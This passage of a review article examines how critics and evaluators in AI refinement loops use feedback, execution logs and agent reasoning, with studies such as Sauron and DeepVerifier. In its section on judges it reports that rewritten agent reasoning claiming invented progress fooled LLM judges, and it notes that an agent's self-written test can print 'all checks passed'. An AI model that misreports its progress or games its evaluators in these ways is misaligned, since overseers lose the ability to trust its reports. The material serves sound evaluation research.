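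Kumar and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of complaints matters more than their number or level of detail, but the evidence is suggestive at best. They noticed the pattern after their planned prediction for IFEval had failed. Follow-up tests on the other two tasks confirmed it, but each compared only three kinds of feedback, including the answer key, which is correct by construction. One of their results also fits this conclusion poorly. When they asked the judge whether the response met every constraint, instead of whether it was good, its rate of false complaints fell from 55.3% to 40.5%, but the revisions did not improve.

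### Generators that do not use good feedback

A well-informed critic can still fail if the generator does not act on the feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer to each problem, and the full solution where one existed, and had it write feedback that withheld the final answer. The generator could try each problem up to ten times. Compared with the message "The answer is wrong!", detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points on competition mathematics, to 73.3%, and by 10.6 points on graduate-level science questions, to 96.5%.

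Yet every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the valid feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7, between 62.8% and 100% of the remaining errors on each dataset were classified as "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not incorporate it. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors, and people agreed with its classifications for 96% of a sample.

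"Resistance" may be too strong for some of these cases, because a generator can understand a correction but lack the skill to carry it out. This probably happened in a task with invented multiplication rules, where no model exceeded 20%. Neither the model's confidence, its likely familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist, and different models got stuck on different questions. Forcing the generator to avoid answers it had already tried improved results further but did not close the gap.

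In that experiment, some of the feedback was faulty despite the answer key. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using tasks that a program can check completely, such as writing a text of an exact length that keeps certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the generator had eight revisions to remove them all. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest of the 19 models to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest models of mid-2026 could therefore almost always meet simple requirements when given exact feedback.

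Among weaker models, larger ones did not always succeed more often. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, reached 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not fully explain the gaps either. Starting from the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirement in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Some models barely changed the length when given feedback to make a small cut or addition.

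Depending on the type of constraint, 79–90% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. One experiment tested whether the conversation history caused this repetition by deleting it from runs that had started to repeat, leaving only the current draft and its report. On the length task, this made two models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, so the new changes often didn't fix the draft.

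Even frontier models still differ widely on less mechanical tasks. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts at a problem with successive attempts, each made after feedback on the previous one. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts and 51.7 points apart when given details of the failed tests. But on an instruction-following benchmark, feedback reduced the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. Some revisions did not address the feedback, and some models submitted the same answer again. Other revisions fixed everything in the feedback but broke a requirement that an earlier answer had met.

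The wording of a critique can contribute to these failures. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined the feedback in a loop that edited code for drawings. Correct feedback sometimes failed because the critic was imprecise or gave no guidance, but the generator, a Qwen model, also left the code unchanged after usable feedback. The best critique may also depend on the generator, since *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that identical critiques helped larger models more.

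A failed revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was bad. To check whether the problem is the critique or the generator's ability to revise, a developer can give the generator an exact account of the faults in a sample of outputs. If it still cannot repair them, a better-informed critic will not help much. In these three measurements of revision (the ten tries, the exact reports and the sequential attempts), generators made a new attempt only after a failure. The results show how well generators repair bad work, but not how often a false complaint would lead them to spoil good work.

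What the critic knows makes a large difference when the generator is capable. Yen and colleagues varied whether the critic could see the grading rubric, and critics that saw it tended to help models fix far more of the failed requirements. Such a critic can pass on requirements the generator never received, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions, as it did in the SELF-REFINE task with the missing concepts. On one of their benchmarks for reasoning from specialist material, five independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with a critic's feedback between attempts.

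## What goes wrong when the evaluator sees the generator's reasoning

Most of the experiments so far favour giving the evaluator more information, but many developers still withhold the generator's reasoning, and they have good arguments for doing so. The reasoning is in effect the generator's case for its own output. Suppose the bridge agent's notes read, "Found Lindqvist's biography. She died in 1949." An evaluator that accepts these notes as fact will check the subtraction, find it correct and approve "18 years". Reading the generator's reasoning pulls the evaluator's judgment towards the generator's conclusion, an effect called anchoring.

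The argument applies most strongly to designs in which one model writes an answer and then evaluates it in the same context. The model has all the information about the run, but it rereads its mistake alongside the reasons that made the mistake look right. If it had noticed that the biography never mentions a bridge, it would probably not have used the page in the first place. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a measurement by Tsui, who gave 14 open-source models identical errors, either in their own output or in text from elsewhere. The models often fixed an error in outside text but not the same error in their own, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%.

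An evaluator that has read the notes may also overlook a paragraph that makes sense only with them, because it can fill in the gap without noticing. The paragraph is still faulty, since the user hasn't read the notes. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about agents that build presentations. The agent works on code, while the audience sees finished slides, so a heading that runs off the edge of a slide may not show up in the code or in the agent's reasoning about it.

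### What an approval is worth

An invented example shows how much anchoring could matter. Of 100 answers, 60 are right. An evaluator that has not read the reasoning approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After reading it, the evaluator still approves 90% of the right answers, but 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 54 | 54 |
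| Wrong answers approved | 12 | 28 |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 82% | 66% |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 28 | 12 |
| Chance that a rejected answer is wrong | 82% | 67% |

Before evaluation, each answer had a 60% chance of being right. Approval raises this to 82% when the reasoning is hidden, but only to 66% when it is shown. Showing the reasoning also makes rejections less reliable, although the evaluator rejects no more right answers than when it is hidden. One in three rejected answers is right when the reasoning is shown, compared with about one in six when it is hidden. In a refinement loop, the generator would revise these right answers and might make them wrong.

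In general, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *r*/*w*, where *r* is the share of right answers that the evaluator approves and *w* is the share of wrong answers it approves. In the example, this ratio falls from 3 to about 1.3. Reading the reasoning might also raise *r*. But *r* cannot exceed 1, so with *w* at 0.7 the ratio cannot exceed 1.43, and an approved answer would have at most a 68% chance of being right.

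### Shared errors

Adding a second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two evaluators, each with the 90% and 30% approval rates, both approve an answer. If their mistakes are independent, the answer now has a 93% chance of being right. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 82%. Letting both read the same misleading notes would make them more likely to make the same mistakes.

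Hiding the notes does not remove every shared error. A fresh copy of the bridge agent's model has the same training, so it may have the same biases. Given the two search results, it might also choose the biography that looks more detailed. A different model might choose better, but models trained on similar text may share this bias.

Tests can have the same problem. *Apodex 1.1*, which describes a system of cooperating agents, points out that a generated task, its tests and its reference solution may agree because all three contain the same error. It therefore requires training tasks to be checked from outside the process that produced the solution. An agent that writes tests for its own code may likewise build the same misunderstanding into both.

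### Judges that believe what they read

*Gaming the Judge* provides the clearest controlled evidence that reasoning can mislead an evaluator. The researchers took 800 runs of agents carrying out tasks on websites and rewrote the agents' reasoning, but kept every action and screenshot the same, so only the rewritten text could systematically change a judge's verdict. In one run, the user wanted a hotel package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the original run because of the wrong date, but passed the version whose rewritten reasoning claimed that the system had confirmed the correct date.

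Two of the five rewriting strategies changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. The other three added false content by inventing progress, blaming the website or quietly redefining the task. Invented progress misled the judges most. It raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed by 20–30 percentage points, while a more confident style usually raised it by 5–10 points. The effect varied a good deal across the nine judges. In the worst case reported for o4-mini, the increase was only 7.5 points, but this more than doubled its original rate. Judges that performed about equally well on the original runs differed in how easily the rewrites misled them, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

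These rewrites were deliberate attempts to mislead, and the judges were mostly models from 2025, so the figures don't show how often ordinary reasoning misleads a current judge. A smaller test was closer to normal use. The researchers gave the same 50 tasks to two agents based on GPT-5 mini, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to write confidently and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges who saw the confident agent's unedited reasoning overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. A developer could cause a similar error by accident, for example by asking an agent for an upbeat tone.

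### Reviews in a fresh context

Song tested separation directly with 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives its F1 score, in percent, for finding the errors under each condition.

| What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, in a fresh session | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
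| Output and original prompt, in a fresh session | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Full session history | 25.7 | 28.6 | – | 27.1 |
| Full session history and a first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper concluded from run 1 that a fresh session beat all the alternatives, but Song later corrected this. Averaged over the runs, the fresh review reliably beat only a second review in the same session, and those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. Its lead over a single review with the full history was small and could be due to chance. Song also left out one run because 92% of its complaints appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's own output.

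Another reason the experiment is a weak test of anchoring is that Song planted the errors, so the session history probably contained no reasoning in favour of them. A reviewer that reads a real generator's history sees the argument that led to the mistake, which could be much more harmful.

The fresh reviewer did worse, however, on errors that concerned whether the output suited its intended setting, finding 13% of them compared with 18% for a single review with the full history. Song did not test this difference, but the loss of useful context could explain it. The fresh reviewer did no better when it also saw the original prompt. This is surprising because Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements removed many false complaints, but the large differences between runs make Song's result hard to interpret. Even the best condition found only about 28% of all the errors.

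DeepPresenter used an isolated critic to produce training examples. After the agent had inspected a slide, the critic received the rendered slide and the files behind it, but not the agent's trajectory. It then named defects, such as low contrast, and suggested changes, such as a different text colour. Gemini 3 Pro served as both agent and critic, so the comparison is between contexts. On the same 300 runs, the isolated critic reported 308 layout defects and 101 rendering defects, while the agent checking its own work reported 212 and 43.

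These counts don't distinguish real defects from false ones, so more complaints are not necessarily better. The critic also had a single task, while the agent checked its slides in the middle of making them. Some evidence suggests the extra complaints were useful. A small model trained on 300 runs with the isolated critic improved by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.12 for one trained on runs without it. The comparison was controlled, but the difference is small.

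*VETR* (Ma, Ai et al., 2026) tested separation within a working refinement loop. The generator edits programs that build 3D scenes, and a verifier compares each rendered image with a target image. The verifier normally starts with an empty context each time. When the researchers gave it a memory shared with the generator, two measures of the difference between the final image and the target rose by 12.7% and 23.7% across 280 tasks. Both increases were statistically significant.

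Removing the verifier raised the same two measures by 6.6% and 28.2%. On the first measure, a verifier with shared memory seems to have been worse than no verifier, although the researchers compared each variant only with the normal system. Anchoring may explain this, or the verifier may have performed worse with a longer context. The shared memory may also have changed the generator's input. The generator clearly depended on its history. Cutting that history from 24 messages to three raised the two measures by 48.5% and 79.0%, so material that helps the generator can harm the verifier.

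One often-cited kind of evidence is much weaker. In *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that when the executor and evaluator in their buddyMe system shared one connection to a model, and therefore one conversation, scores were too high by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They say that separating the two brought scores closer to those of human experts. But they give neither the number of runs nor the experts' scores, so the figure is best read as a developer's observation. In their later experiments, the evaluator is also a different model from the executor. If they changed the model at the same time as the context, either change could explain the difference.

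### Developers' reasons for separation

Other accounts explain a design without testing it. The Apodex developers argue that a verifier that inherits the generator's whole trajectory easily anchors on the generator's assumptions, so their verifiers work in separate contexts and check one claim at a time. Each verifier tries to refute its claim by looking for counterexamples, consulting a different kind of source or checking names, dates and formulas. In one mode, the software accepts a final answer only after an independent verifier has run.

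In the bridge case, the claim might be "The bridge's chief engineer died in 1949", with the biography attached as evidence. A verifier that reads the page will find that it describes a mining engineer and never mentions the bridge. It can detect this mismatch without the agent's search history or its reasons for choosing the page. However, the check depends on which claims the main agent sends. If it sends only "1949 − 1931 = 18", the verifier will confirm the arithmetic and miss that the biography is of the wrong person.

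Microsoft's *Evaluation-as-Search* hides its search strategy from the evaluator to prevent a bias in the opposite direction. An evaluator given the weakness a question was meant to expose might be biased toward finding a failure and mark down a good answer. In a test on 239 answers, the system's evaluator detected 91.6% of the factual errors the researchers had planted. This shows that an evaluator with the right source can do well without seeing the process, but the researchers do not report how well it would do if it saw the search strategy.

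Anthropic separates its hosted agents' grader for a similar reason. It does not separate the evaluator behind Claude Code's goal command, which has no tools and depends on the agent's conversation.

### Checking the world instead of the agent's account

A more radical form of separation ignores the agent's account and measures what its work achieved. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit the sign-up pages of a web application to attract more users. After each edit, a simulator that the agent could not access counted how many simulated users signed up. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit, testing each in three runs of six edits.

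| Basis for keeping an edit | Unhelpful edits kept | Helpful edits rejected | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's reading of the claim, the files and the changes | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% by definition | 0% by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits would help, but 56% of them did not. These claims are unsurprising, since the agent made each edit to raise sign-ups, but they are useless for deciding which edits to keep. In one run, the loop recorded six improvements, even though sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over the first three edits and then fell to 91 as the agent added testimonials and other standard marketing features.

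The stronger model did better, but four of the nine edits it kept had reduced sign-ups. Anchoring is a poor explanation for this, since the model also rejected three of the eight helpful edits. It lacked information about how the simulated users would respond, which neither the files nor the agent's account contained. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, and the same model kept no unhelpful edits. The experiment is a small pilot, and it had no condition that removed the agent's account but left the files visible. It therefore supports checking outcomes, but doesn't show how much harm the account did.

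An outside measurement can also be too narrow. When the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address, the simulator counted more sign-ups and the edit was kept. The judge had objected to a change of this kind because it would add unverified accounts, and a real business might well agree with the judge. A measurement also doesn't show what went wrong. Park and Choi found that an agent told only whether its edit had been kept reached 110.0 sign-ups on average, compared with 113.0 when it also saw the counts. Reliable verdicts seem to have mattered more than detailed feedback in this task, but trying another edit to a web page takes much less work than redoing a long investigation.

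### Treating the record as evidence and the reasoning as claims

The arguments for showing the trajectory and for hiding it conflict less than they first seem to. The experiments with hidden evidence found large losses when evaluators could not see the execution record, while the case for separation is mainly about the generator's explanations. A developer can therefore show the evaluator the record and refuse to count the generator's reasoning, or its claims of success, as evidence. In practice the line runs through the middle of many logs:

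| Item in the log | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A page or database result that a tool returned | That the source contained this text or value |
| A query, click or file edit | That the agent took this action |
| The output of a test that the agent wrote | That the test printed this, but the test itself needs checking |
| "I confirmed that this is the right engineer" | Only that the agent claimed it |

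The third row is easy to overlook. If an agent writes a script that prints "all checks passed", the log will contain those words as a tool result, even though the agent chose them.

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that follows this rule. The system answers questions about sports, and an evaluator later splits each answer into factual claims and checks them against the log. Tool results and the instructions the agent had loaded can support a claim, but the agent's own statements, which the evaluator also sees, serve only as context. The system does not assume that a claim supported by the log is true, because a tool may have returned something false.

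Two of its diagnoses show how specific a critique can be without the agent's reasoning. In the first, the agent reported that Kobe Bryant had won 920 regular-season games, when the correct number was 836. The log showed that the database query had included games in which Bryant did not play, although the agent had already loaded an instruction to exclude them. Adding the missing condition removed 84 games and gave the correct total. The evaluator could therefore report that the agent had ignored an available rule, and the developers recommended training examples that apply that rule.

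In the second case, which looked similar, a ranking of basketball players by shooting accuracy should have included only those with at least 2,000 successful shots. The agent's query required 2,000 attempts instead, which put the wrong player first. This time, the loaded instructions did not mention the requirement, so the developers recommended changing the instructions rather than the model. An evaluator that saw only the two wrong answers could not have distinguished the two causes. However, Chen and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and did not measure how much the rule itself contributes to the system's performance.

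*A2Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder version of the rule. Its verifiers read a search agent's whole run, including its reasoning, and decide whether it supports the agent's answer. They must break the answer into claims and cite a retrieved source for each. If the evidence is insufficient, they must label the claim partly supported or unsupported instead of guessing. In the bridge case, the claim that the bridge's engineer died in 1949 should fail because no retrieved page connects the bridge to the mining engineer.

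Telling a judge to distrust the reasoning is less reliable than withholding it. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that warned judges not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the task, the actions and the screenshots. With the warning, invented progress raised the rate of wrongly passed runs by 18 percentage points instead of 27 for GPT-4o, by 3 instead of 7.5 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 32 instead of 36 for the smaller Pixtral. Often, the judges that resisted better also recognized fewer of the successful runs. Withholding the reasoning had a similar drawback, as described earlier.

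VETR avoids this problem by having an ordinary program read the execution record. The program finds edits that a later line of code overwrote, builds versions that restore them, and runs those versions to check whether the edits take effect. The verifier then judges only the resulting image. On 27 harder tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, this step reduced the two measures of error by 41.8% and 32.2%. The step can run up to six extra programs for each proposal, so some of the gain may come from additional attempts. Still, VETR shows that a refinement loop can use detailed information about the run without showing the verifier the generator's account of it.

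The record can mislead an evaluator too. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several risks when judges compare trajectories, including a preference for the longer one even if the extra steps add nothing. The bridge agent could look more thorough by opening ten irrelevant pages, because the log would show the extra work but not whether it was useful. Judges may also overlook a call to a tool that does not exist, or a wrong value passed to a real one.

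### Faults in the reasoning itself

The rule works badly when the agent's mistake is in its reasoning and doesn't show in its actions. Suppose the bridge agent opens both correct pages but takes "opening" to mean the reopening in 1940, and answers "18 years" because 1958 − 1940 = 18. The record contains the right dates, so an evaluator can work out that the answer should be 27. It could guess from the arithmetic where 18 came from, but it would need to see the reasoning to confirm the misreading. If the agent had solved the problem from memory, the execution record would be almost empty, and the evaluator would have little besides the answer to judge.

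A bad reason can also lead to a good result. If the more detailed biography had been the right one, the record would show two searches, two relevant pages and a correct subtraction. The agent's note would still show that it had chosen the page by its length. A critic that never sees the note can't warn against this habit, which will fail on another question. That matters little if the critic only has to approve the present answer, but it matters a great deal if the feedback is supposed to improve later work.

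In such cases, the evaluator needs the reasoning, but it can test the reasoning instead of trusting it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses VeryTrace, a method that converts a reasoning trace into a structured form and checks its calculations, its conclusion and how its steps depend on one another. A second model judges the rest. The method works best for mathematics and explicit calculations. No calculation can show that "opening" meant 1931, so the second model has to decide, and the reasoning may still anchor its judgment.

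The evaluator could also give its verdict after reading only the output and the record, then read the reasoning to find out why the mistake happened. For the original bridge error, it would first object that the biography never mentions the bridge. After reading the agent's note, it could add that the amount of detail was a poor reason for choosing the page. The reasoning would make the critique more specific without influencing the first verdict.

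The buddyMe evaluator similarly scores the work first, running any code it can. Only then does it receive an argument of at most 200 characters from a "Defender", a separate module that argues for the executor. The Defender accepts the evaluation about 70% of the time, and later rounds usually change the score by no more than 0.05. This could be because the first scores were fair or because the evaluator had become anchored to them. Wang and colleagues do not compare the final scores with independent ones, so we can't tell which from their results.

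## Letting the evaluator look up parts of the trajectory

Developers can keep the execution record outside the evaluator's context and give the evaluator tools to search it, rather than forwarding the whole record or withholding it. In the bridge case, the evaluator could search the log for "Lindqvist" and get back the query, the two results and the page the agent opened, without reading the rest of the log. However, the evaluator will miss anything it doesn't search for.

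*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version. The system writes yes-or-no questions about a task, splits the agent's log into short chunks, summarizes each chunk and uses the summaries to find passages relevant to each question. It agreed with human verdicts on 26 of 42 general questions and 28 of 38 programming tasks, while a judge that saw only the task and the final output agreed on 24 in each set. These differences are too small to mean much, but the system's mistakes are informative. Sometimes it retrieved a passage from the agent's plan and treated it as proof that the agent had carried out the plan. On a question about who wrote a paper, it accepted a wrong answer because it relied on the log.

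### How Sauron reaches a verdict

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier that checks what each retrieved passage supports. In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but its log contains 51 events and the rubric has 30 criteria. The criteria include that the stored savings goal is $20,000, that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data, and that the agent consulted the user's Chase account before it reported the total.

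Sauron works in four steps:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a short overview of the run, which can guide the search but cannot count as evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator (an LLM with search tools) queries the log and the final state, meaning the files and stored values that the run left behind. Each query has a size limit. By default, a search of the log returns at most 20 matches, and no response exceeds 24,000 characters.
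3. The investigator proposes claims and gives the exact location of the source for each. A program checks simple claims, such as whether a stored value equals $20,000. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited text, which should keep it from anchoring on the investigator's reasoning. Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason.
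4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it, and saves those claims and their locations as a receipt.

For the Amazon criterion, the investigator finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that a tool returned during the run. Both claims pass the check, so Sauron fails the criterion. Nothing in the report alone suggests that $1,147 is wrong. A critic with this receipt could write that the total is $685.48 too low and cite both places, but it would need more queries to find out why.

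If the investigator runs out of budget before it settles a criterion, Sauron fails the criterion and adds a marker that evidence is missing. A developer who uses Sauron in a refinement loop should pass that marker to the generator. Otherwise the generator can't distinguish a real fault from an unfinished check, the same problem it has with "insufficient evidence".

### How much the log, the queries and the checks contribute

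Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96 at identifying failed criteria. Gandalf, a judge that can inspect the final state but not the log, reached 0.92 and cost 30% more. Autorubric, which reads only the request and the final reply, reached 0.65. A fourth judge, Agent-as-a-Judge, could read both the state and the log but scored only 0.52. Its fixed workflow suited these tasks poorly because its developers had designed it for code generation.

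Gandalf's score suggests that most faults in these runs left some evidence in the final state or the reply. Sauron's lead over it was 0.03 on criteria about outcomes and 0.07 on criteria about the process. The researchers also removed parts of Sauron one at a time and retested it on 860 decisions:

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
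| Whole log in the context instead of queries | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| A separate investigation for every criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

The loss of 0.15 is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had added many cases that depend on the log. In the second row, queries save money but do not improve verdicts. Reading everything worked slightly better but cost three times as much. Reading everything was possible here because the runs were fairly short, with a median of 53 events in the main test.

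Another experiment used 637 pairs of runs, each with one run containing a planted fault and one without. For example, the researchers deleted a tool call and its result, inserted a claim about an action that never happened, or changed a stored value so that it contradicted the log. They scored each judge by its detection rate on the faulty runs minus its false-alarm rate on the clean ones. Giving the judges the whole log raised Autorubric's score from −0.17 to 0.71 and Gandalf's from 0.09 to 0.67. Both judges improved more by raising fewer false alarms than by detecting more faults. Sauron scored 0.95 and cost $0.21 per run, while Autorubric cost $0.26 and Gandalf $0.99 when they had the log.

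Selective access is unlikely to explain Sauron's lead over these two judges, since Sauron did just as well with the whole log in its context. The gap was widest where the log and the final state disagreed. When a stored value contradicted the log, Sauron scored 0.90 and Gandalf scored −0.27, although Gandalf could inspect both. Sauron's investigator has instructions to compare the two sources, which may matter more than how it retrieves them. But when an action was in the wrong order, Autorubric scored 1.00 with the whole log and Sauron scored 0.69.

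Each test gave all the judges a criterion aimed at the planted fault, such as whether a particular call had succeeded, so they knew where to look. A critic in a refinement loop usually lacks such a criterion. A rubric for the bridge question might require only a cited source and a correct subtraction. An investigator using it would have little reason to query the search results and discover the second Anna Lindqvist.

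Sauron can also give good evidence for a complaint that people would not make. Its verdicts differed from the human ones on 65 criteria in the main test, and in 48 of those cases it interpreted the criterion more strictly than people did. One criterion required the report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. Sauron marked the criterion as failed because the report said "May 22" without the year. Only three of the disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

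### Finding real errors in long logs

Planted faults are easier to score than natural ones, but they may also be easier to find. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, collected 148 logs in which people had marked the errors that agents made. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Sanayei and colleagues ran three verifiers on these logs with GPT-5.6 Sol and measured the share of marked errors that each one found:

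| Verifier | General tasks, right place | General tasks, right place and type | Software tasks, right place | Software tasks, right place and type | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% | $841 |
| Gandalf | 53% | 25% | 24% | 6% | $441 |
| TRAIL's own judge | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% | $405 |

These measures don't penalize a verifier for naming extra places, so some of Sauron's lead may come from naming more of them. On a score that penalizes false reports of an error type, its lead over Gandalf was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.46 on general tasks and 0.68 to 0.61 on software tasks.

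Queries did not save money here. The verifiers had to rule out 21 types of error in each log, and ruling one out can mean reading the whole log. Sauron therefore cost about twice as much as the other two verifiers. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron cost $202 and still beat both of them running on Sol.

### DeepVerifier's follow-up questions

Some trajectories are too long for any model to read at once. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, studied research agents whose trajectories averaged 8.2 million tokens. Their verifier, DeepVerifier, starts from a summary and uses it to decide what to check.

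To build a list of common mistakes, two annotators compared failed runs with human solutions and marked 555 errors, most often in how the agents found sources. DeepVerifier uses this list to evaluate new answers. One model summarizes the trajectory step by step, listing each source the agent visited and what it learned there. It compares the summary with the list of mistakes, flags suspicious steps and writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each tied to a source. A second agent, with web access, answers the questions, and a judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the generator receives a brief reflection and at most three instructions. According to the prompt, long or complex instructions would confuse the generator.

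For the bridge answer, a good question would be "Does this biography say that Anna Lindqvist worked on the Harwick Bridge?" The answer is no, and the instruction could be to search for her name and the bridge's name together. The summary lists only sources that the agent visited, so the second agent would have to find the right biography on the web.

Wan and colleagues tested the verifier on answers to web-research questions. Their percentages correspond to 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong:

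| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 0.73 |
| Web agent without the targeted questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 0.62 |
| Judge without the web agent | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 0.25 |

Without targeted questions, the web agent tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original mistakes. The questions helped it catch ten more wrong answers, but it also rejected seven more right ones, so DeepVerifier judged only three more answers correctly overall. The experiment doesn't show how much the trajectory contributed, because every version of the verifier used it.

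In a refinement loop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, rose from about 52% to 56.5% after two rounds of feedback and 60.1% after four. By the tenth round it was down to about 59%. Wan and colleagues explain that the feedback soon fixes the wrong answers it can, while the verifier keeps rejecting some right ones. GPT-4.1 gained less, rising from 29.5% to 32.5% after two rounds and ending at 31.9%. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find, accuracy with Claude rose from 5% to 10% in two rounds and then settled at 9%.

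These gains may not all come from better criticism. The researchers report no comparison in which the agent tried again without feedback. DeepVerifier may also give the generator the answer if the second agent has found it, so the generator would benefit from that agent's research as well as from the critique.

### Comparing summaries, whole logs and queries

| | Summary | Whole log | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
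| Cost | A model reads the log once, and later calls are short | Every call includes the log | Low for narrow questions, high for broad ones |
| What the evaluator may miss | Details that the summary omits | Details lost among irrelevant text | Anything it does not search for |
| Typical failure | A bad choice looks like a routine step | The log is too long for the context | An empty search looks like proof that something never happened |

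Sauron partly guards against the last failure. When the investigator claims that the agent never used a particular tool, a program checks every recorded call. An ordinary search with no matches does not count as proof. A model still has to read and interpret the relevant events to check broader claims, such as the claim that the bridge agent never confirmed the engineer's identity.

A developer can combine these methods by using a summary as an index. Sauron's evaluator uses an overview of the run to find places to look, but can't base a verdict on it. Removing the overview left F1 unchanged but raised the cost by 15%. Lookup tools only help if the evaluator uses them, and Sheshanarayana and Goli's verifiers usually didn't request the evidence they were missing.

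Sanayei and colleagues did not test Sauron against agents trained to exploit it, for example by writing misleading text into a file or message.

### Better verdicts and more useful critiques

Sauron's results concern verdicts and locations. Its receipts contain most of what a specific critique needs, but the researchers did not test whether giving them to a generator improved its work. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade critiques directly and found that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a useful explanation.

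Their judges reviewed customer-service and coding agents one step at a time, with access to everything the agent had seen up to that step. Annotators graded 1,131 critiques of flagged steps. They found that 49% identified a faulty step and explained the fault correctly, 26% identified a faulty step but explained it badly, and 25% objected to a step that the judge should not have flagged. The strongest judge agreed with the annotators on location about 88% of the time and on reasoning about 65%. Scoring only locations would have missed much of this weakness in explaining faults. The judges were open-weight models, and stronger ones may explain faults better.

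Pisupati and colleagues also ran a small test in which a judge could ask a customer-service agent to retry each step once. The agent did significantly better only when the judge's prompt included 20 critiques that annotators had approved, and the effect was small.

### Traces as feedback for optimizers

Experiments on automatic optimization give more direct evidence that trajectories help with repairs. In these experiments, a model called an optimizer rewrites an agent's prompt, or the code around the agent, after seeing how the agent performed. The optimizer reads the evidence itself instead of a critic's account, so the experiments test how useful the trajectory is for choosing a repair, not how critics word their feedback.

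*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) used Claude Code as an optimizer to rewrite the code around a model that classifies text. The optimizer always had earlier versions of the code and their scores. In one condition it also had summaries written by an LLM, and in another it could search the full traces as files. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu et al., 2026) ran a similar comparison for prompts. Its middle condition gave the optimizer a score for each example and the evaluator's feedback on failures, but hid the inputs and the traces. This is close to giving a generator critiques without the trajectory they are based on.

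| Task and optimizer | Scores only | Scores with summaries or feedback | Traces available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, Claude Opus 4.6 (Lee and colleagues) | 34.6 | 34.9 | 50.0 |
| Multi-hop questions, GPT-4.1 mini (Dumitrescu and colleagues) | 39.3 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
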